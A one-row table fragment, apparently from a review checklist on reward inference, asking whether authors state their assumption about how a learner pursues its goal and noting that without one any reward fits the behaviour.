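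| Do they say what they assume about how the learner pursues its goal? | Without such an assumption, any reward fits |
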